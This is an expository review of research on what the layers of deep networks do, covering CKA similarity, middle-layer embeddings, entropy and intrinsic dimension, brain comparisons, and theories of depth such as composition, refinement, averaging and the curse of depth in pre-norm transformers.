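Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by running the same m inputs through both. X and Y are the layers' activations, with one row per input. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the dot product of every pair of rows, so they record how similar each layer makes every pair of inputs. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, give the formula:

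CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, first centres both matrices so that every row and column averages zero. It then multiplies matching entries, sums the products and divides by (m − 1)². The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs identically and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score, and the layers can have different numbers of units.

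Suppose two layers, A and B, process the same four photographs: a black cat, a white cat, a black car and a white car. Layer A has one unit, which outputs 1 for cats and −1 for cars. Layer B has the same unit and a second one, which outputs 1 for black and −1 for white. The products add up to 16 for A with B, 16 for A with itself and 32 for B with itself, so the score is 16/√(16 × 32), or about 0.71. A layer with only the colour unit would score 0 against A.

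### Vision transformers and ResNets

Raghu and colleagues compared vision transformers and ResNets that had mostly been trained on the same 300 million labelled images. Because the data and the objective were the same, the models differed mainly in architecture.

Early and late layers were much more alike in the vision transformers than in the ResNets, whose layers fell into distinct lower and upper groups. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled about the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. Relative depth is therefore a poor guide when comparing architectures. The vision transformer's last layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly update the class token, which ResNets don't have.

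This uniformity can be compatible with the progression from colours to objects that other researchers found in the features of vision transformers, because similar layers can still add new information, as they do in language models. In the example, layer B has a colour feature that layer A lacks, yet their similarity score is 0.71. The uniformity is also only relative, because at least one vision transformer divides into phases whose layers are not interchangeable.

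#### Early global attention

One cause of the difference is the distance over which early layers combine information. For each attention head, Raghu and colleagues calculated the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The lowest layers contained both local and global heads, while all the heads in the highest layers were global. The researchers then compared the output of groups of heads in the first block with that of early ResNet layers. The most local heads resembled those layers most, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased. Global heads in the first block therefore seem to compute something that an early convolutional layer cannot.

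Vision transformers learn their local heads from data. When the two largest models were trained only on the much smaller ImageNet dataset, their early layers did not develop local attention, and they classified images much less accurately. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information early is important for good performance. The experiment can't establish this, because too little data could have caused both the missing local attention and the lower accuracy. The early layers of language models also learn to attend to nearby tokens.

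#### What skip connections carry

The other cause is the residual connection, also called a skip connection. Raghu and colleagues measured its importance by dividing the length of the vector that bypasses a layer, z, by the length of what the layer adds, f(z):

ratio = ‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

The ratio was higher in the vision transformer than in ResNet-50 throughout the network, and it also changed with depth. In the first half of the vision transformer, the class token passed through largely unchanged while the layers added much more to the patches. In the second half, the layers mostly changed the class token. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' evidence that the class token can collect its information late.

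Raghu and colleagues tested whether skip connections cause the similarity between layers by training vision transformers without them in one block. The representations before that block then had little in common with those after it. Removing the connection from a middle block lowered accuracy by only 4%. Much of the similarity between early and late layers therefore comes from information that the residual stream carries forward, so it is weak evidence that the layers perform similar computations.

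#### Differences that come from the readout or the data

Some apparent effects of architecture come from how the network is set up to classify images. In the last block of a vision transformer, the vector at each interior position was still most similar to the image patch that started there. ResNets preserved location much less well. ResNets classify an image from the average over all positions, while these vision transformers used a class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify from the average of its patch vectors, it lost much of this advantage.

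Linear probes gave a matching result. In the model trained with averaging, a probe on one patch from the last layer classified the image about as accurately as a probe on all patches. In the model with a class token, probes on single patches did poorly. Ghiasi and colleagues had more success with single patches from a class-token model, so the choice between averaging and a class token is not the only influence, but this small design choice at the output does affect part of what the last layers do.

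The amount of training data also affects later layers more than early ones. A vision transformer trained on 3% of the 300 million images had early layers very similar to those of one trained on all of them, but the later layers needed far more data to become similar. For the larger vision transformers, probes on middle layers were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the model had been trained on the full collection than when it had been trained on ImageNet alone.

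### Which layers transfer to new tasks

Changing the training objective while keeping a transformer architecture tests a different explanation. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how useful each layer's vectors are for tasks the model did not train on. For language models, they used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), such as sorting customer messages by topic or grouping similar articles. These tasks use a layer's vectors as an embedding, a numerical summary of a text.

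In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, gives scores for three models. The smallest gain was in an 8-billion-parameter model adapted for embeddings, from 64.7% at the last layer to 66.8% at the best one. In Pythia 410M, the score rose from 49.8% to 53.3%.

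The last layer of Pythia 410M failed to come first in 96.6% of tasks, but if all 24 layers were equally good, it would still fail to come first in about 96%. Choosing the best of many layers by its score also inflates that score slightly. The better evidence that earlier layers outperform the last is that performance rises and then falls over many successive layers.

Skean and colleagues then ran a similar test on five vision transformers, using probes to classify ImageNet photographs. The table combines both sets of results.

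| Model | Input | Training objective | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Text | Predict the next token | Intermediate |
| Mamba | Text | Predict the next token | Intermediate |
| BERT | Text | Fill in hidden tokens | Intermediate |
| AIM | Images | Predict the next patch | Intermediate |
| BEiT, MAE | Images | Fill in hidden patches | Last |
| DINOv2 | Images | Give altered copies of an image similar vectors | Last |
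| ViT | Images | Name the labelled class | Last |

AIM treats an image as a sequence of patches and predicts each patch from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. It was the only one of the five image models trained this way, and the only one whose best layers were in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective, rather than the type of data, is the main cause of the pattern.

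The image rows support this conclusion better than the text rows do. BERT does not predict tokens in sequence, yet its best layers are also intermediate, so sequential prediction can't be necessary for the pattern in text. BEiT and MAE have an objective broadly similar to BERT's, but their accuracy rises until the last layer. The same kind of objective can therefore have different effects on text and images.

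The tests also favour some of the image models. ViT was trained on class labels, so a probe for classes tests its last layer on nearly the same task. MAE uses a separate decoder to reconstruct pixels, and researchers discard this decoder after training, so the remaining layers may never have had to produce pixels. In AIM and in language models, the final layers have to prepare a specific prediction, which may make their vectors less useful for other tasks.

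#### An earlier case

Image GPT (Chen et al., 2020) is another image model that learns to predict a sequence. It reduces an image to a palette of 512 colours and predicts the colours one at a time. Skean and colleagues list it among earlier cases in which intermediate layers gave better results than the last layer.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, examined three sizes of image GPT. For 90,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured how many of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at a given layer belonged to the same class, a test that needs no trained probe. Class information was clearest around 40% of the way through the network.

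The evidence that sequence prediction moves an image model's most useful layers towards the middle comes from two families of models, AIM and image GPT. Both also differ from the other image models in ways besides their objective, including size and training data. A stronger test would train the same transformer on the same photographs with different objectives and compare the layers.

### The entropy valley

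Skean and colleagues explain the usefulness of middle layers by compression. They measure it with matrix-based entropy. Z is a matrix with one row for each token in a prompt, and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, each of which gives the share of the vectors' total squared length along one direction once divided by their sum:

pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

S_α(Z) = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

The researchers mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which gives the ordinary entropy formula, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If four tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, each direction has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and if all four vectors point the same way, it is 0. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of directions, which is 4, 2.6 and 1 for these three cases.

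In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. The drop develops during training and is greater in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters. AIM shows a similar drop and rise. Skean and colleagues suggest that predicting a sequence leads a model to discard irrelevant detail in the middle of the network, which leaves a more useful summary.

Their own results for other models do not fit this explanation well. BERT's entropy stays high at all depths. Mamba, which has no attention and processes text by updating a running state, predicts the next token like Pythia, but its entropy curve is much flatter. Yet the best layers in both BERT and Mamba come before the last one. So a model can have useful intermediate layers without an entropy valley, and predicting the next token does not always produce a strong valley.

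Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has discarded anything, because the formula as written gives more weight to longer vectors. If one of the four perpendicular vectors becomes ten times as long as the others, its direction has a share of 100/103. The entropy then falls from 1.39 to 0.16, or an effective 1.2 directions, even though the other three tokens are still as distinct from one another as before.

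#### Where text embeddings are weakest

A newer study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), disputes the link between low entropy and good embeddings. It tested whether layers group sentences by meaning or by shared words. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses the original's words with a different meaning. For "the dog chased the cat", the paraphrase might be "the dog ran after the cat" and the distractor "the cat chased the dog". A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

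The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, performance often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the upper ones. Scores on several kinds of MTEB task, including classification and retrieval, showed the same pattern. A probe that identified the current token from its vector was also least accurate around the middle, so these layers represented both the words and the meaning poorly.

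The weak region lay at about 40–60% of depth, around where entropy reached its minimum and began to rise. Embeddings were usually best in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. One embedding model, which lets every token draw on the whole text, had a similar weak region even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so entropy doesn't seem to be the cause.

Both teams find that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about where the best one is. They tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. If Rizwan and colleagues are right about newer models, the contrast with image models is smaller than it appears in the table, because the most useful layer would be a little before the end in language models and at the end in most image models.

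### Intrinsic dimension

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers can identify any point on it. Similarly, a layer with thousands of units may produce vectors that lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface is its intrinsic dimension.

Researchers often estimate it with a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each of N points to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest neighbour, r₂:

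d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂ᵢ / r₁ᵢ)

For points along a line, the logarithm of the ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first-neighbour distance averages 1, so the second neighbour is typically about 2.7 times as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions the average is 0.05, and the second neighbour is only about 5% farther away.

Ansuini and colleagues applied this method to convolutional image classifiers in 2019. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell to between 13 and 24 at the output. A natural interpretation is that the network first expands its description of an image and then discards information that isn't needed to classify it.

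Valeriani and colleagues found a similar early rise and fall in the intrinsic dimension of image GPT's representations. The first peak was 25 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. The dimension then fell to about 22 at around 40% of depth, where class information was clearest. In the two larger models, it rose again to a lower peak near the end. In all three models, its output value was close to its input value.

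The value of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found at the output of classifiers. Image GPT may therefore reach something like a classifier's final description well before its midpoint, although it was trained without labels. It may then use the remaining layers to return to representing individual colours, much as the late layers of a language model return to representing tokens.

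Networks with similar curves can still transform their representations differently. Valeriani and colleagues also measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours change from one layer to the next. In convolutional classifiers, only the very last layers change the neighbours substantially. In image GPT, about 30% change per layer in the first 40% of the network and about 10% per layer after that, until another reorganisation at the end.

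#### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models. Layers in this phase were the first whose vectors worked reasonably well on other tasks. These layers were also similar enough across models that one model's vectors could predict another's. Models that entered the phase at an earlier layer tended to be better at predicting text.

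In image GPT, however, the most useful layers came after the peak, at the minimum in dimension. The two results are compatible, since the first layers that work on other tasks need not be the ones that work best. But a high dimension evidently doesn't indicate the same kind of content in both models.

The high-dimensional phase may also be compatible with the low entropy that Skean and colleagues found in the middle of Pythia, because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. They measure entropy across the tokens within one prompt, while studies of dimension usually take one vector from each of many prompts. The tokens of a single text could become more alike while different texts spread out in more directions.

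#### A rise that cannot be real

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that in almost all standard networks, the true intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next. The early rise therefore cannot be a real increase in intrinsic dimension.

Their proof uses the pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN and related methods are designed to estimate. It measures how quickly the share of the data near a point x shrinks as the surrounding ball gets smaller:

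d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r approaches 0

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and μ is the share of the data inside it. On a flat sheet, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the data, so the dimension is 2.

Nearly all the operations in these networks are Lipschitz, meaning they can't increase any distance by more than some fixed factor C. Points within r of an input x therefore end up within C · r of the layer's output for x. The ball of radius C · r around the output holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around x did, so the share of data can't shrink any faster as the balls get smaller. This means that a Lipschitz operation can flatten a two-dimensional sheet of data into a line but can't turn it into a solid block, because the dimension can fall or stay the same but can't rise.

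Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found that the estimates rise in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, especially in the early layers, and in a ResNet when they examined one class of photographs at a time. They also showed that the estimates fall further below the true value as the true dimension grows. Since the error varies between layers, even the shape of the curve of estimates across layers is not a reliable guide to how the true dimension changes.

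The curves still reflect a real change in the spacing between neighbouring points, and that change is similar in many networks. But early layers do not literally expand the data into more dimensions. This is the geometric counterpart of the fact that later layers cannot add information about the input.

Convolutional networks also change width across their layers, which complicates comparisons. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that comparisons between layers are more reliable in transformers, whose width stays constant. The curves for language models and image GPT are therefore easier to compare with each other than with those for convolutional classifiers.

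### Protein models

Protein language models can be used to test whether these patterns depend on human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models treat each amino acid as a token. There are about 20 common kinds. Some models predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 26 models from seven families in *From Words to Amino Acids*. They skipped one layer at some positions and measured the effect on later layers at other positions, as Csordás and colleagues had done with language models. In most families, skipping an early or middle layer changed much of the later computation, while skipping a late one changed little. Neighbouring late layers also had high CKA scores.

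Late layers mostly refined a prediction in models trained with next-token prediction, with prediction of hidden tokens, and with diffusion, in which a model learns to restore a sequence in several steps. This pattern is therefore not limited to text or to next-token training. The objective made some difference, since the models that did not predict in sequence also had a group of early layers with weak effects on other positions.

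Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict how mutations affect proteins, in 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the larger models of most families, performance improved up to the middle layers or somewhat later and then levelled off. It did not fall in the last layers, as it can in a language model. One reason may be that the test used the models' own predictions of amino acids, which the late layers prepare.

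ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure, was an exception. Its performance barely changed over the first 60% of layers and improved mostly after that. The vectors for a protein's sequence and for its structure were very similar in those early layers and diverged later. The early layers may mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form, which would delay the rest of the computation.

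### Comparisons with the brain

In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) compared every layer of 37 transformers with brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each brain region and each layer, they calculated how different the responses to each pair of photographs were, then correlated the results for the regions with those for the layers. Like CKA, this method compares how two systems arrange the same inputs.

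The layers of image models corresponded to visual areas in order. Early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, matched the shallowest layers best. A region on the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement matched the deepest layers. A third region, which responds to places and the layout of scenes, matched a broad range of layers. The study used vision transformers, so the order does not require small receptive fields.

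The language models received written captions of the photographs. They mainly matched the brain region for bodies and movement, with no progression from early to late layers. The match was already present in the first layer, then increased and levelled off. Across models, the strength of the match in the first layer had a correlation of 0.97 with the level eventually reached.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla warn that the image models and language models received different kinds of input. The image models and the brain both started from a photograph, while the language models started from a caption such as "a man walking a dog", which already names what is there. Given that input, one would expect the gradient to be missing, so its absence is little evidence about how language models use their depth.

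A fairer comparison uses brain responses to language itself. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and found that intermediate layers generally match the brain best. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports a close correlation between a layer's estimated intrinsic dimension and how well it predicts brain responses. Given the problems with those estimates, the correlation may reflect some other property of the layers.

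Some studies do find that the order of a language model's layers matches the order of language processing in the brain. In one by Rahimi and colleagues, summarised by López-Cardona and colleagues, people listened to stories while models processed the words, and early layers corresponded to early stages in the brain and later layers to more advanced ones. The study measured how much each preceding word contributed to the model's next prediction, so it is not directly comparable with studies that use the layers' vectors.

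In models that process recorded speech, early layers match brain areas for hearing. Deeper layers retain much of the acoustic information, and once researchers remove its influence, these layers match language areas only weakly. After Moussa and Toneva trained such models further on brain recordings, the early layers were still acoustic, but the late layers matched language areas strongly. The extra training helped create this clear progression from sound to language.

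*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas as fairly general, with examples from vision, hearing, touch and movement. It cites a study of language as a possible exception. The reason may again be the input, since most language models start with words rather than a raw signal.

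## Theories of what depth is for

Experiments on trained networks show how their layers behave, but theories of depth also predict how much a network should improve as it gets deeper. The usual measure is the loss, the error that training minimises, which for a language model is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The theories of composition, smooth refinement and ensemble averaging make different predictions about the loss, the features and the effect of deleting layers.

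| | Composition | Smooth refinement | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | New ones at each level | The same ones, increasingly accurate | The same ones, estimated repeatedly |
| Change from layer to layer | Large, and may stop early for simple inputs | Small, in similar directions | Small, in mostly unrelated directions |
| Removing one layer | Breaks whatever later layers build on it | Mild damage | Mild damage |
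| Loss as the number of layers ℓ grows | Depends on how many levels the data have | Falls roughly as 1/ℓ³ | Falls roughly as 1/ℓ |

Since deletion can't separate refinement from averaging, researchers have to compare the directions of successive changes or measure how fast the loss falls.

### Composition and nested rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied composition using artificial data whose structure they knew fully. Their random hierarchy model generates labelled examples by replacing a class label with one of m alternative groups of s features, chosen at random. It then replaces each feature with a group of s simpler ones in the same way, and continues through L levels. In a picture, the label might become a face and a body, the face might become eyes and a mouth, and these might become edges. Alternative groups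 for the same feature are synonyms, and no group can stand for two different features.

Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 synonyms for each feature, groups of two and three levels. Each example is then a row of 2³ = 8 symbols, and the rules can generate 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, different examples. In tests with two levels, networks with only two layers needed a significant fraction of all possible examples to learn the task. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the data had levels needed far fewer:

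examples needed ≈ n · mᴸ

Here n is the number of classes, so the three-level task needs about 8 · 8³ = 4,096 examples. With a fourth level, there would be about 280 trillion possible examples, but the task would need only about 32,768 of them.

To see how the networks did this, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Swaps at level l stopped mattering from layer l + 1 onwards. This is a strict form of composition, in which the second layer in effect replaced each group of symbols with the feature it stood for, the third did the same with groups of those features, and so on.

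The networks could find synonyms because synonymous groups appear as often as each other within any given class. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between groups and classes, deep networks mostly stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples. Depth therefore helped only when simple features were correlated with the class.

These experiments show that composition is efficient for data with nested rules, but not that photographs have such rules. The researchers applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, they estimated that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide and the assumptions are guesses, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs have nested rules.

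Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) provide more direct evidence from real images in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*. They built an 11-layer network whose edge filters were fixed, so it learned only how to combine their outputs. It learned one layer at a time, without labels, by keeping the combinations that varied most across photographs. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

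The researchers then asked people to match sets of photographs that had strongly activated the same channel in the last layer. People chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 60% when only the last layer was trained. Guessing would give 50%. The last layer's recognisable features therefore depended on what earlier layers had learned, as composition requires. But the network lacked the usual residual connections that carry earlier features forward, so the result may not apply to ResNets or transformers.

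### Nested rules in language

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, changed the task from naming a class to predicting the last symbol of a sequence. Symbols from the same group are strongly correlated. Symbols that are farther apart share only a higher-level feature, so their correlation is weaker, and a small training set can't distinguish it from noise. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation through level k is:

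Pₖ = v · m²ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − m/vˢ⁻¹)

Here v is the number of different symbols at each level. With 32 symbols, 8 synonyms and groups of two, the first level needs about 340 examples, the second about 22,000 and the third about 1.4 million. Each additional level needs 64 times as much data as the one before.

Transformers trained on these sequences improved in steps at roughly the predicted training-set sizes. Convolutional networks showed similar steps, and their layers began to ignore synonyms at one level after another. In the classification task, by contrast, the networks learned all levels at about the same training-set size, probably because a class label gives the same distant signal for every level, while a neighbouring symbol makes the lowest level much easier to learn than the others.

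Cagnetta and Wyart also trained small transformers to predict characters in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, the rate at which correlations between characters fell with distance implied that a model needs about seven times as much data to use twice as much context. When they limited the context, the loss levelled off as this relationship predicted. This supports the link between data and context, but it doesn't test whether successive layers represent successive levels of grammar. Text without nested rules might give similar curves if its correlations also weakened with distance.

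Some evidence also suggests that networks don't always default to nested rules. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments with data that either a nested grammar or a simpler process could have produced. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, consistently learned the nested grammar rather than the simpler process.

### Refining one estimate

Residual networks are hard to explain by composition because they still work after many of their layers are removed or reordered. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks improve an estimate of the same features. A ResNet has several stages, and the feature maps change size only between them. On this account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate and the later blocks refine it. Composition would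 then occur between stages, when the network moves to more complex features.

If unit i is estimating a feature whose final value is Aᵢ, its activation aᵢ after any block should be right on average:

average of (aᵢ − Aᵢ) = 0

The researchers tested this on ResNet-50 with 5,000 photographs. The average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of errors shrank from block to block in every stage. In the last stage, the early blocks tended to underestimate the final values.

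This agrees with refinement but is a weak test, because the final value is wherever the feature ends up, and even a series of random steps gets closer to its own endpoint. Normalization inside the blocks also helps keep their average contribution near zero.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If a block adds a small vector F(h) to its input h, the loss changes by approximately:

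change in loss ≈ F(h) · g

Here g is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If g is (2, 1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0), the loss falls by about 0.2. Training to reduce the loss should therefore lead each block to add a vector that points against g.

In four ResNets that classified small photographs, the blocks' changes to the features pointed against the gradient of the loss on average. This tendency was strongest in the later blocks, which also made smaller changes. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the features drastically, and the first block added a vector up to twice as long as its input. Removing one of these early blocks could ruin the network's accuracy, while removing a later block usually had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks create new features and later blocks refine them.

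The contrast was weaker in the other two networks, a standard 110-layer ResNet and a wider one. Both have extra convolutional layers between stages, which may create the new features that most residual blocks then refine. So whether a block composes or refines features depends partly on the rest of the network.

The later blocks mainly helped with borderline images, where a shift of less than 10 percentage points in probability was enough to change the answer. The next block corrected the answer for many of these images. The tuned lens showed that language models also approach their final prediction gradually.

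However, layer contributions that point against the gradient are consistent with averaging as well as refinement. Layers that each add an independent estimate of the right answer would also lower the loss, and their contributions would point against the gradient on average.

### Inverse depth scaling

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* tried to separate the two in language models. It measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer:

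θ = arccos(h · h_next / (‖h‖ ‖h_next‖))

In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the stream by close to 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned it much less. The researchers grouped about two million tokens by the pattern of these angles. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made similar turns, close to a reference path that turns about 26 degrees per layer. For the other 0.4%, the stream stopped turning early. The tokens the researchers checked from this smaller group were the first tokens of documents.

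In deeper Pythia models, the first and last layers made similarly large turns, but each middle layer turned the stream less. The average turn was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If depth served composition, we would expect a deeper model to keep the same early layers and add new levels after them. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same general pattern as Pythia. OPT models were a partial exception, because their last layer didn't make an especially large turn and their last few layers may perform a separate operation.

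Smooth refinement predicts that neighbouring layers push the stream in similar directions, but the angles between neighbouring updates were large. This favours averaging but doesn't exclude composition, because an update half as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by 27 degrees whether it contains a new feature or another estimate of an old one.

#### The loss formula

The researchers then fitted a formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how model size and data affect loss. With the fitted exponents, it is:

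loss = a/m^0.98 + b/ℓ^1.2 + c/D^0.30 + e

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers and D the number of training tokens. The constants a, b and c set the size of each term, and e is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The formula's average error was 0.4%.

The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers divides the depth term by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the depth term accounts for 0.10 of the loss, doubling the depth lowers the loss by about 0.06. An exponent of 1, which averaging predicts, would halve the term, and an exponent of 3 would divide it by 8.

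Counting only the layers between the first and the last gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the results gave an average exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. That is hard to reconcile with the original estimate from the same data, so the exponent is probably less certain than the resampling suggests.

A more basic problem is that the wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, so separating the effects of width and depth depends on the form of the equation, which the researchers proposed but did not derive. Some theories predict that the depth term falls exponentially instead. The fit also covers only language models, so it can't show whether loss falls with depth in the same way in image networks.

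#### A teacher and its students

To find out which exponent each use of depth produces, the researchers trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers, the students, to imitate a 128-layer teacher. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its residual stream followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, so the stream moved more like a random walk.

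A student with ℓ layers can follow the smooth path in ℓ steps, each with an error of about 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their total grows with the square root of their number, so the total error is about √ℓ/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss depends on the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³.

Students can't divide the random walk into steps this way because its path isn't smooth. Instead, each of the ℓ layers can estimate the whole transformation and contribute 1/ℓ of the result. Independent errors of size 1/ℓ add up to √ℓ/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

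The students mostly behaved as predicted. Those imitating a smooth teacher reached an exponent of about 3 by the end of training, while those imitating a random teacher stayed near 1. The middle layers of the students with a random teacher also resembled those of language models, with even turns that became smaller in deeper networks and little similarity between neighbouring updates. Giving each student block a more accurate way to follow a smooth path raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the random one.

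This supports averaging in language models, but an exponent near 1 could also come from smooth refinement that training has not perfected. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 before training was complete, and training was very slow when the teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few answers. Next-token predictions are often similarly concentrated. Large angles between neighbouring updates are also weak evidence alone against a smooth path, because even students of the smooth teacher had them, although they were smaller than in students of the random teacher.

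#### Averaging within groups of layers

The researchers suggest that a language model has groups of layers with different functions, and that averaging happens within each group rather than across the whole model, as it would in one large ensemble. Once the model has enough groups, extra layers mostly make the groups larger.

They illustrate this with the 36-layer Pythia-12B, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" and then restored one original vector at a time. Restoring a vector at one of those tokens helped the model recover the answer in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the vector at "downtown" helped in a later group. No single layer in either group was decisive.

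The example is only one prompt, but it shows how averaging could coexist with the two-step path from Dallas to Austin. The order of the groups could be essential even if the order of layers within a group hardly matters. Greff and colleagues gave a similar account of ResNets, although in ResNets the stages are part of the architecture.

### The curse of depth

Late layers may also change little because of how the network is trained. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the position of the normalization step. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition (post-norm). Most current language models normalize only the input to each attention or MLP part (pre-norm). If F is one of these parts, the two designs are:

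post-norm: h_next = Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

In a pre-norm model, the stream can keep growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that this makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's direction. If L layers add independent unit vectors, the stream's length is about √L. After one layer, another unit vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees. After 64 layers, the stream's length is about 8, and the same vector turns it by only about 7 degrees. A late layer therefore has to produce a much longer vector to turn the stream as far as an early layer does.

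Sun and colleagues trained two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalization was placed. In the pre-norm model, late layers were very similar to one another, and removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the early layers were similar and could be removed with little harm, while late layers mattered more. The same difference appeared between BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, and the Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models. This is strong evidence that the placement of normalization influences which layers are important.

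Their mathematical argument is less conclusive. It shows that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Late layers do almost nothing only if growth is near the upper limit, so pre-norm makes the problem possible but not inevitable. Sun and colleagues proposed reducing the growth by dividing the normalized input to layer l by √l. They report that this method, LayerNorm Scaling, lowered the loss in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

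#### Testing the explanation

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares LayerNorm Scaling with a method that starts with a shallow model and repeatedly deepens it during training by copying four layers from the middle. Two versions of this method, MIDAS and LIDAS, copy slightly different layers. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

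| Training method | Loss | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Grown (MIDAS) | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown (LIDAS) | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

LayerNorm Scaling did not make the late layers more useful. The model trained with it reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the ordinary model did, and skipping its late layers had less effect on later tokens. The grown models relied more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. On one reasoning task, they improved up to the last layer, while the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18.

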